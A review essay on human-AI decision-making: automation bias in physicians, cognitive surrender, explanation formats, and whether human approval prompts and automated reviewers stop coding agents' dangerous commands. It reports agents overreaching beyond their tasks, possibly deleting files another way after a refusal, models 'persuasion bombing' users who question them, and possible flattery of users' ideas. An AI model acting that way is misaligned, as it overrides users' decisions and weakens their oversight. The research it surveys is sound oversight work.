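One example involves a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is about 6.5%. If both flag the patient using separate evidence, the chance is 83%. But if the model rereads the doctor's scan and always flags the same patients, its agreement adds no information. The chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who neglects the correlation will believe it is 83%.

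In the general version, the person and the model each estimate a quantity by averaging clues from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the model's clues that the person already has. Let *p*, *h* and *m* be the precision of what was known beforehand, of the person's clues and of the model's clues, where higher precision means less random error. If *T* = *p* + *h* + *m*, the average squared errors are:

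- person alone: 1/(*p* + *h*)
- model alone: 1/(*p* + *m*)
- person with the model, neglecting correlation: 1/*T* + 2λ*m*/*T*²

The term 1/*T* is the error the person would have if the two sets of clues were separate, and 2λ*m*/*T*² is the error added by counting shared clues twice. Even a weak model helps if the person already has less than half of its clues, but if the person has more than half, a weak model makes them less accurate, because the double-counting adds more error than the new clues remove.

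When *p* and *h* both equal 1 and the overlap is 0.45, the pair beats either member alone until the model is about 1.5 times as precise as the person. With an overlap of 0.67, it does so only when the model is between about 0.7 and 1.1 times as precise. With an overlap of 0.85, it never does, and the best policy switches directly from the person alone to the model alone as the model becomes more precise.

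A person who allowed perfectly for the overlap between their own information and the model's would never do worse by seeing the model's estimate. Amin and colleagues conclude that if models keep improving and people don't learn to use them better, the model alone will eventually outperform the person and model together. They suggest training models to predict what people miss, and designing displays that separate new information from what the person already knows. In the alert example, the model could mark which of its reasons come from logs the analyst has already read.

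Nobody has yet used this theoretical framework to measure the overlap in a real job. It also assumes that the overlap stays fixed as models improve, which would be false if a model gained a new source of data. The prediction that the model alone will decide best depends most on the assumption that people never learn, and the usual experiments are poorly suited to testing that assumption.

### Do experiments give people a chance to learn?

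People can learn when to trust a model only if they find out who was right. Berger and colleagues argue that most experiments omit this feedback and therefore underestimate how well a practised pair could perform. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that a typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 papers included any condition with feedback.

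Synergy averaged −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, although neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. Synergy was then −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. One plausible reason is that explanations make advice more convincing whether or not it is right, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. The figure of 0.30 rests on 24 effect sizes, and its margin of error runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues also examined three studies with data on individual cases. Participants moved towards the better-performing AI over time, but only when they had useful information about its performance. Learning to defer to a better model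 would help the pair match the model's performance, but to exceed it, the person would need to learn which cases the model gets wrong.

The objection is also weaker for jobs that, like the experiments, give people little feedback on their decisions. A security analyst who wrongly closes an alert may hear about it months later or never. The discouraging results are probably a fair guide to such jobs unless the employer arranges feedback, for example by regularly showing analysts how their past disagreements with the model turned out.

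### Individuals and pairs at Procter & Gamble

Product development involves more than choosing between two answers. For *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues ran an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in mid-2024. They randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4, now an old model. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Everyone spent a day on a real problem from their own business unit, and expert judges scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

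Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it, and adding a colleague to a person with AI barely changed the average. Technical staff working alone without AI proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff proposed more commercial ones, but their proposals were about equally technical when they used AI.

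A colleague may still help produce exceptional ideas. About 6% of individuals without AI wrote a proposal that ranked in the top tenth, compared with 15% of pairs with AI. Individuals with AI did only slightly better than individuals without it. The gap between pairs with AI and individuals with AI could be due to chance (p = 0.06), as could the gap between pairs with and without AI (p = 0.19).

Participants first produced five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time, so people using the model seem to have become slightly worse at the judgement that *q* measures. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the model may have flattered people about their first ideas, or that people find it harder to judge ideas they didn't fully work out themselves. The groups with AI still produced better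 proposals, because their ideas were better to begin with.

The experiment shows augmentation but can't show synergy, because the researchers never had the AI write proposals alone. This gap is serious because many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences. A current model working alone would probably score higher than GPT-4 would have, so the missing comparison matters more to any company that wants to apply the result now.

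### When average accuracy is the wrong test

Most of these comparisons count every error equally, but some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose that 1,000 security alerts include 10 real attacks. The model alone misses 5 attacks and raises 45 false alarms. With an analyst, it misses 2 attacks and raises 78 false alarms. Accuracy falls from 95% to 92%, so the result would count against synergy in a meta-analysis. But the team catches three more attacks, with 33 more false alarms. If a missed attack does more than 11 times as much harm as a false alarm, the company is better off with the analyst.

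The Kickstarter forecasts show that the more accurate forecaster isn't always the more useful one. Csaszar and colleagues also collected a joint ranking from 346 managers, which scored only 0.19 for accuracy, compared with 0.45 for the best investor. Yet the managers' top five projects raised 85% as much money as the five most successful projects, while the investor's top five raised only 50% as much. A few projects raised most of the money, so the managers' many mistakes about mediocre projects barely affected this result. With only 30 projects, chance may explain much of the difference between the managers and the investor.

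In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about medical scans and bail decisions, and recommend measures that weight each error by how serious it is. They also accept augmentation as the right test where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine. If a judge must make the decision, for example, the test is whether the judge decides better with the model than without it.

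However, high stakes alone don't justify adding a person. The analyst in the example is worth keeping only because the analyst corrects the serious errors. An employer has to check that this is true, because Bainbridge's bored operators were likely to miss rare failures, and in some trials people followed a model's wrong advice even when they would have been right without it.

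## Do people notice when a model's advice is wrong?

People miss many of a model's errors, even when they have had training and are free to ignore the model. But the usual figures overstate the model's influence, because they include people who might have given the same wrong answer without its help.

### Overreliance and underreliance

*Overreliance* means following the model when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means overriding it when it is right. Suppose two security analysts, A and B, each decide whether 100 alerts are real attacks, and the model advises them correctly on 80 of them.

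| | Model right (80 alerts) | Model wrong (20 alerts) |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst follows the model | A: 76, B: 64 | A: 16, B: 4 |
| Analyst overrides the model | A: 4, B: 16 | A: 4, B: 16 |

Both analysts make the right decision on 80 alerts, so an employer who measured only accuracy would see no difference between them. But A follows 80% of the wrong advice and rejects only 5% of the right advice, while B follows 20% of the wrong advice and rejects 20% of the right advice. A warning that the model makes mistakes might help A, but it could make B reject even more good advice.

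Underreliance may explain an early result that surprised many researchers. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnoses. The model alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for physicians with conventional resources, according to *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). However, some of the physicians with GPT-4 may never have seen its best answer because they had little experience of prompting, so their low scores don't by themselves show that they rejected good advice.

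Overreliance is also hard to measure without knowing what the person would have decided alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) estimates this using 260 spoken consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. In some, a GPT-4o-based assistant displayed possible diagnoses as the doctor talked. In the others, it produced diagnoses but did not show them to the doctor.

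When the assistant was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% if they couldn't. Most of the agreement might have happened anyway, so the 17-point difference is a better estimate of overreliance than the 55.8%, though a difference that size could be due to chance in such a small study (p = 0.09). The assistant was useful overall, as doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. At least one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

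### Trained physicians and planted errors

Training doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could also use conventional resources. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

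Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received sound recommendations from ChatGPT-4o for all six cases. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in then scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis. Physicians given only sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

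The average probably understates the effect of a single error, because three of the second group's six cases came with sound advice. If performance on those three was unaffected, the physicians lost an average of about 28 points on each of the other three.

But the trial had no group that worked without the model, so some of the gap may come from sound advice helping the first group rather than flawed advice misleading the second. Even a physician who ignored every planted error would have missed the help that the other group received. The trial therefore shows that physicians' results depend heavily on the quality of the model's advice, but not how much worse bad advice is than no advice.

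The same caution applies to an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that used a simulated AI system rather than a language model. As *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

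### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, included people working alone. They define *cognitive surrender* as adopting a model's answer with little scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgement. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over a defined piece of work, such as long division, but keeps thinking about the problem.

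Participants answered seven questions, each designed to have a tempting wrong answer. A well-known question of this kind asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation.

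People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People who could consult a chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The 79.8% figure has the same weakness as the doctors' 55.8%. The chatbot gave wrong answers that many people also give unprompted, and people are probably more likely to ask for help with questions they can't solve. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of the harm.

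Access to the chatbot still raised the average score. About half of its answers were wrong, so the two results combine to about 51%, five points higher than when people worked alone. If people treated every model the same way, any model that was right more than about 36% of the time would raise their average score. Accepting answers uncritically can therefore improve results, and Shaw and Nave agree that surrender isn't always irrational. But people couldn't tell when surrender had led them to a wrong answer. Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, and people who received more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident.

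Overconfidence matters most when a person could pass a hard case to someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people admit uncertainty less often when given AI advice, even if the advice is wrong, and even if researchers pay them to be accurate. An analyst who would have escalated an unclear alert may close it because the model gave a verdict.

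Shaw and Nave's second study gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. The time limit lowered scores but didn't clearly change how well people separated good advice from bad. In the third study, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right ones, so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

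The improvement looks smaller when compared with how the same people did without the chatbot. Each participant answered one question unaided. With money and feedback, people got 64.2% of these unaided questions right, but only 45.5% of the questions on which the chatbot was wrong, a drop of about 19 points. In the control group the figures were 42.4% and 30.7%, a drop of about 12 points. One unaided question per person is a rough baseline, so the two drops may not differ. Money and feedback made people better at the questions in general, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm from bad advice. The study also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

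In the first study, people who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. People with a higher *need for cognition*, a tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, did better when the chatbot was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly found, across three of its experiments, that people who scored higher on a scale of susceptibility to persuasion were somewhat easier to persuade. Low need for cognition had the clearest link to being persuaded.

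The evidence does not fully support the term "surrender". Shaw and Nave recorded what people answered, how confident they were and whether they opened the chat. Someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would produce the same data as someone who copied the answer without reading it. The difference matters for design because a reminder to think might help only the person who copied.

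### Who should answer first?

People who see the model's answer before giving their own may *anchor* on it, which means starting from it and adjusting too little. Having the person answer first gives the team an independent judgement and makes any disagreement visible, but the person must then do the full job every time and may defend a poor first answer.

Everett and colleagues paired 70 US physicians with a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to act as a collaborator, and varied which answered first. One group saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own. The other wrote their answers first and then pasted them into the system along with the case. In both groups, the model could then produce a table that compared the two sets of diagnoses, marked where they disagreed and criticised each one.

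Physicians scored 85% when the model answered first and 82% when they answered first. The second group had scored 75% using only conventional resources, before seeing the model's answer. The model alone averaged 87%. The gap between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The group that saw the model's answer first did about 9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient.

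This supports letting the model go first less than it seems to, because the model was better than the physicians on these cases, and anchoring on a stronger adviser raises the average score. The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show which order helps physicians catch them.

Other evidence suggests that people catch fewer of a model's mistakes when they see its advice first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. Physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first. The best order may therefore depend on whether the employer cares more about the average result or about catching rare, serious errors.

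Physicians who committed to an answer before reading the model's analysis were still willing to revise it. Fourteen of the 43 in that group never chatted with the model beyond the required steps, but all 14 changed something after reading its analysis. Across the group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

The model also anchored on the physicians' diagnoses, despite instructions to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues compared the model's lists when the physician went first with those when the model went first. The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the physician went first, but in only 3% where the model did. A second opinion that repeats the first makes the two more likely to share errors and may also make the physician more confident.

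A simple remedy is to have the person record an answer where the model can't see it. The model then works from the case alone, and a separate step compares the two answers. Everett and colleagues wanted two independent assessments, but asking the model to ignore text already in its input was an unreliable way to get them.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Asking for the person's answer first is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes the person think before accepting advice. Other versions delay the model's answer or show it only on request. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested all three in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before today's chatbots existed. The forcing designs reduced overreliance more than showing the AI's advice with an explanation did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was also greater for people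 with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, so the people most likely to accept a wrong answer may benefit least.

Newer cognitive forcing functions are better suited to long generated text. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for example, people examined the assumptions behind a plan a model had drafted for a writing project, or worked through "what if" questions about it. Such questions give the reader something specific to look for, unlike a delay.

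Any step that applies to every case takes time even when the advice is good, but a cue that picks out doubtful cases could focus the effort on those. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, tested this idea with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician diagnosed six cases, and the researchers again planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

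One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. The group with these cues scored 7.6 points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. The physicians saw the benchmark accuracy and the individual ratings together, so the trial doesn't show which one helped.

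The traffic light may also work less well outside the experiment. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason to expect the three rating models to make the same ones. But models often share real errors, and if all three make the same mistake as the advising model, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

### When do explanations help?

An explanation can expose an error if the reader can check part of it. A radiologist who reads that a diagnosis is based on a mass in the left lung can look for the mass. If the reader can't check any of it, a fluent explanation mostly makes the advice more persuasive.

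Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without help, 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list.

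Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their figures on who followed what support only part of this:

| Format | Model's own accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first item) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

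The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed far fewer wrong diagnoses than those who saw the list, but no fewer than those who saw a bare diagnosis. Compared with a bare diagnosis, the reasoning seems to have helped radiologists accept correct diagnoses more than it helped them reject wrong ones.

The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so some of the radiologists' improvement may have come from better answers. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the model was correct, but disappeared when they kept only cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this removed the cases in which the format could make the most difference. The comparison of wrong diagnoses is also rough, because there were only four to seven cases per format, and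 they were not all the same across formats.

The list's poor result is still a useful warning that a physician may stop looking for a sixth option because five look thorough. Spitzer and colleagues cite older research in which people shown a list of possible causes failed to notice what it left out.

Explanations have also done little to protect people from a consistently biased system. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues that used an image-reading system, not a language model. Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and adding explanations reduced the loss to about 9.

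Readers' prior knowledge seems to matter at least as much as the format. Digital Health Insights describes a study in which primary care physicians and lay people judged pictures of skin lesions with different kinds of AI help. The language model's explanations easily swayed the lay participants. Columbia DBMI, in what appears to be an account of the same research, says physicians tended to use an explanation to check their own thinking, while lay people were more likely to adopt it as their own. Explanations therefore give lay people less protection against wrong advice, even though they need advice more than physicians do.

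### A co-pilot that speaks up only when it sees an error

A model can also protect independent judgement by staying silent while the person works and interrupting only if it detects a likely mistake. The person does the whole task first, so they have no early answer to anchor on, and in most cases they have no alert to read. However, people may come to treat silence as approval, which is also a form of automation bias.

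The largest test of this arrangement took place at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* describes a study of nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, in which some randomly chosen clinicians used AI Consult, a GPT-4o tool built into their electronic records, while the others gave their usual care. The tool checked the clinician's notes and decisions in the background and showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a warning and red for a serious safety concern. In one visit, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic from a prescription.

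Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to iAfrica. These are relative reductions, so for every 100 diagnostic errors without the tool there were about 84 with it. Independent physicians judged what counted as an error.

This is stronger evidence of practical value than a laboratory test with six written cases, because the clinicians were treating real patients under normal pressure. But OpenAI funded the study and took part in it, and its own account, *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), presents the tool as a success. The study also compared the tool only with no tool, so it can't show whether staying silent works better than offering a diagnosis at the start of every visit.

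iAfrica reports that two patients died during the study, and that reviewers thought both deaths might have been preventable if clinicians had followed the tool's alerts. If that account is right, the most serious failures happened because clinicians relied on the tool too little, and making them generally more sceptical of AI would have been the wrong response.

### When the model argues back

People often check a language model's answer by questioning the model. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues studied what happened when 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used a language model on business problems and some of them checked the model's facts, pointed out inconsistencies or disagreed outright.

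The model usually defended its answer more strongly instead of reconsidering it. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes replies full of appeals to credibility, logic and emotion, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* reports that the model also gave users large amounts of data and analysis they hadn't requested. This gives the consultant more to check, so a careful user can end up with more unchecked material than a careless one. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that the model's behavior compromises the whole idea of keeping a human in the loop.

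That conclusion seems too broad. Skills4Good AI reports that all 132 of the consultants' attempts to check an answer led to escalation, but models don't always escalate. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a physician told the model that the patient it had described as feverish didn't have a fever, and the model immediately agreed and thanked the physician. Escalation also doesn't prove that the consultants changed their minds, and some of the model's original answers were presumably right and worth defending.

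A model that tends to agree with whatever the user believes is no better as a check, because a physician with a mistaken objection will get the same agreement as one with a valid objection. Whether the model resists or agrees is therefore not good evidence of who is right.

Current models are also very persuasive. In experiments from June 2026, frontier models were more persuasive than expert humans in conversation, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Persuasion was the goal in those conversations, so the results don't show how often a model giving advice will talk a user out of a correct objection. But they do make it risky for users to judge whether an answer is true by how convinced they feel.

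Checking outside the conversation is safer. A consultant who doubts a market-size figure can open the original source or redo the calculation, and a physician can return to the scan. If a second model is the only check available, it should receive the case without the first model's answer or the user's objection, since either could influence its reply.

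## Does approving an agent's actions prevent harm?

People can check bad advice before acting on it, but an agent acts on its own mistakes unless something stops it. The usual safeguard is a prompt asking a person to approve the action. The largest test so far suggests that people who see these prompts all day approve most of the dangerous actions along with the harmless ones.

### How approval prompts work

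Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent can read files freely, but when it tries to run a command, the software shows the developer the command and waits for an answer. The developer can allow it, refuse it, or tell the software to stop asking about commands of that kind. This is level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation.

The developer can in principle stop any action that triggers a prompt, but almost every request is harmless. Suppose the agent makes 200 requests a day, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and reading a request properly takes ten seconds. In a five-day week, the developer would spend nearly three hours reading to stop one bad command. Reading the other 999 requests would not change the decision to approve them. Developers who stop reading finish sooner and usually suffer no harm, so approving without reading becomes a habit. Researchers call this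 *approval fatigue*.

Users who read every prompt may still approve a harmful action. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. A user might reasonably let an agent read a customer list, then twenty prompts later let it send a file to an outside address without realising that the file contains the list.

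In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle an agent's requests for approval. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people were judging themselves. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

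Many users turn approval prompts off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed prompts or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review played a part in 105. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of those, and had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear in 31.

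Asking a person for approval more often can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500, and the second has the worse outcome. For example, if a person stopped 80% of the dangerous actions among five requests but only 5% among 500, the first guard would prevent more harm even if it referred only a tenth of the dangerous actions. It would lead to 8% of them being stopped, compared with at most 5% for the second. The paper's results come from modelling, so the real size of the effect depends on how quickly people tire.

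### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published direct evidence on whether approving an agent's actions prevents harm. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

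Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The company also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved and allowed six that people refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
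|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the automated reviewer or the person could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the reviewer alone. The human check adds so little mainly because people caught few commands, and partly because they tended to notice the same ones as the reviewer. Even if their misses had been independent, people would have caught only about 16 of the reviewer's 116 misses, which would have added 1.5 points.

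The protection also depends on who makes the final decision. The calculation above assumes that a person can block commands the reviewer allows but can't approve commands it blocks. If the reviewer only flagged commands and left the decision to the person, the person could undo most of the protection, since testers approved 85% of the commands that the reviewer would have blocked. People would probably check a command more carefully if it came with a warning, but Anthropic didn't test that.

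People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate didn't change. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the commands at random points, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others. Approval fatigue would produce such a decline, but fatigue within the session can't explain why people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. They may have already had a habit of clicking through prompts, trusted the agent, or not understood the commands, and each would need a different remedy.

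The 13.6% rate may not apply to all approval prompts. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the figures to explain why it was making automated review the default. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose customer database is at risk may read more closely, though people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual.

The planted commands were also unlike everyday mistakes. An agent is more likely to delete the wrong branch while tidying up than to propose something obviously destructive. Such errors are probably harder for people to notice, but they are harder for the automated reviewer too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions that Claude had attempted while trying to be helpful. The company had found some of these actions because an employee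 refused them, so attentive users do sometimes stop real mistakes.

Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. In May and June 2026, Anthropic re-examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, looking for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also don't show how common harm is in unflagged sessions.

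Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people can't keep confirming actions safely. But he notes that the reviewer still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the reviewer also resists prompt injection.

### A better result with everyday tasks

Approval prompts did much better in an independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software each supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The agent attempted 18 actions: 11 were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

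Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. Several differences from Anthropic's test could explain this. More than a third of the requests were overreach, so a participant who read carefully soon found something to refuse. There were only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Yan's experiment can't show which of these differences mattered most.

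An agent can also overreach without doing anything dangerous. About 88% of these participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome, but only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

A second group received fewer prompts because a model let eight routine actions through and referred only the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so removing harmless requests didn't help, at least in a session this short. Both groups saw the same wording in their prompts, so participants in the second group may not have realised that the model had singled these actions out. A third group set standing rules beforehand, but mostly chose to have the agent ask, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach it asked about.

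All three groups reported a high sense of control, so an employer can't judge an approval system by asking users whether they feel in control.

### Approving plans instead of single actions

In everyday use, Claude Code users refuse about 3% of individual actions. This low rate doesn't by itself show that they are careless, because fewer than 3% of the actions may be objectionable. Anthropic's earlier figure was 7%. The fall could mean that users are paying less attention, that the agent is making fewer bad requests, or both.

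Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they are clearly willing to say no. They see a plan before the work starts, in ordinary language, and it concerns what they want, which they know better than the model does. Approving a command means judging a technical detail they have delegated, often in code and in the middle of the work.

However, the 39% figure doesn't show how many users would notice a dangerous step in a plan, because someone who rejects a plan may simply prefer another approach. The contrast suggests that decisions about aims, scope and method belong in the plan, where people engage with them. For example, a user can rule out any change to the live database once, instead of checking for one in 200 separate commands.

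Users who approve a plan still have to make some decisions later, because an agent may go beyond the plan or encounter something unexpected. One option is to interrupt them only for actions that are hard to undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions through its API, Anthropic judged that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so these interruptions would be rare. That estimate relies on Claude's classifications, and if a system mislabelled a dangerous action as reversible, the action would run without the user's approval.

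Another option is to add a checkpoint partway through the task, where a person confirms the agent's work so far. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming only at the end. This preference doesn't establish whether people catch more errors that way. But a checkpoint could show them the combined effect of several actions, such as that a customer list is about to leave the company.

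Some products already match the kind of oversight to the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Declining a task doesn't depend on anyone's attention, which matters because Google DeepMind, as the same document notes, expects attackers to cause approval fatigue deliberately or to hide harmful actions behind harmless-looking summaries.

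Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users reject a whole approach, not only a single action. Otherwise, when a user refuses a command that deletes files, the agent may try to delete them another way. They warn that fifty approvals in a row may reflect tiredness, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

### Interrupting instead of approving

In Anthropic's data from February 2026, experienced Claude Code users turned off manual approval more often than newer users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening.

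The reasons for interrupting only partly support that reading. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped it because they had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but users seem to have interrupted mostly to get the work done.

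The increase in interruptions is also modest, from about 5% of turns to 9%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* comments that experienced users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action.

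Watching an agent work is a poor defence against fast mistakes. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and a command can delete a folder before the user has read it. Watching works better against slower errors, such as an agent spending half an hour on the wrong part of a program, as long as something looks wrong to the user.
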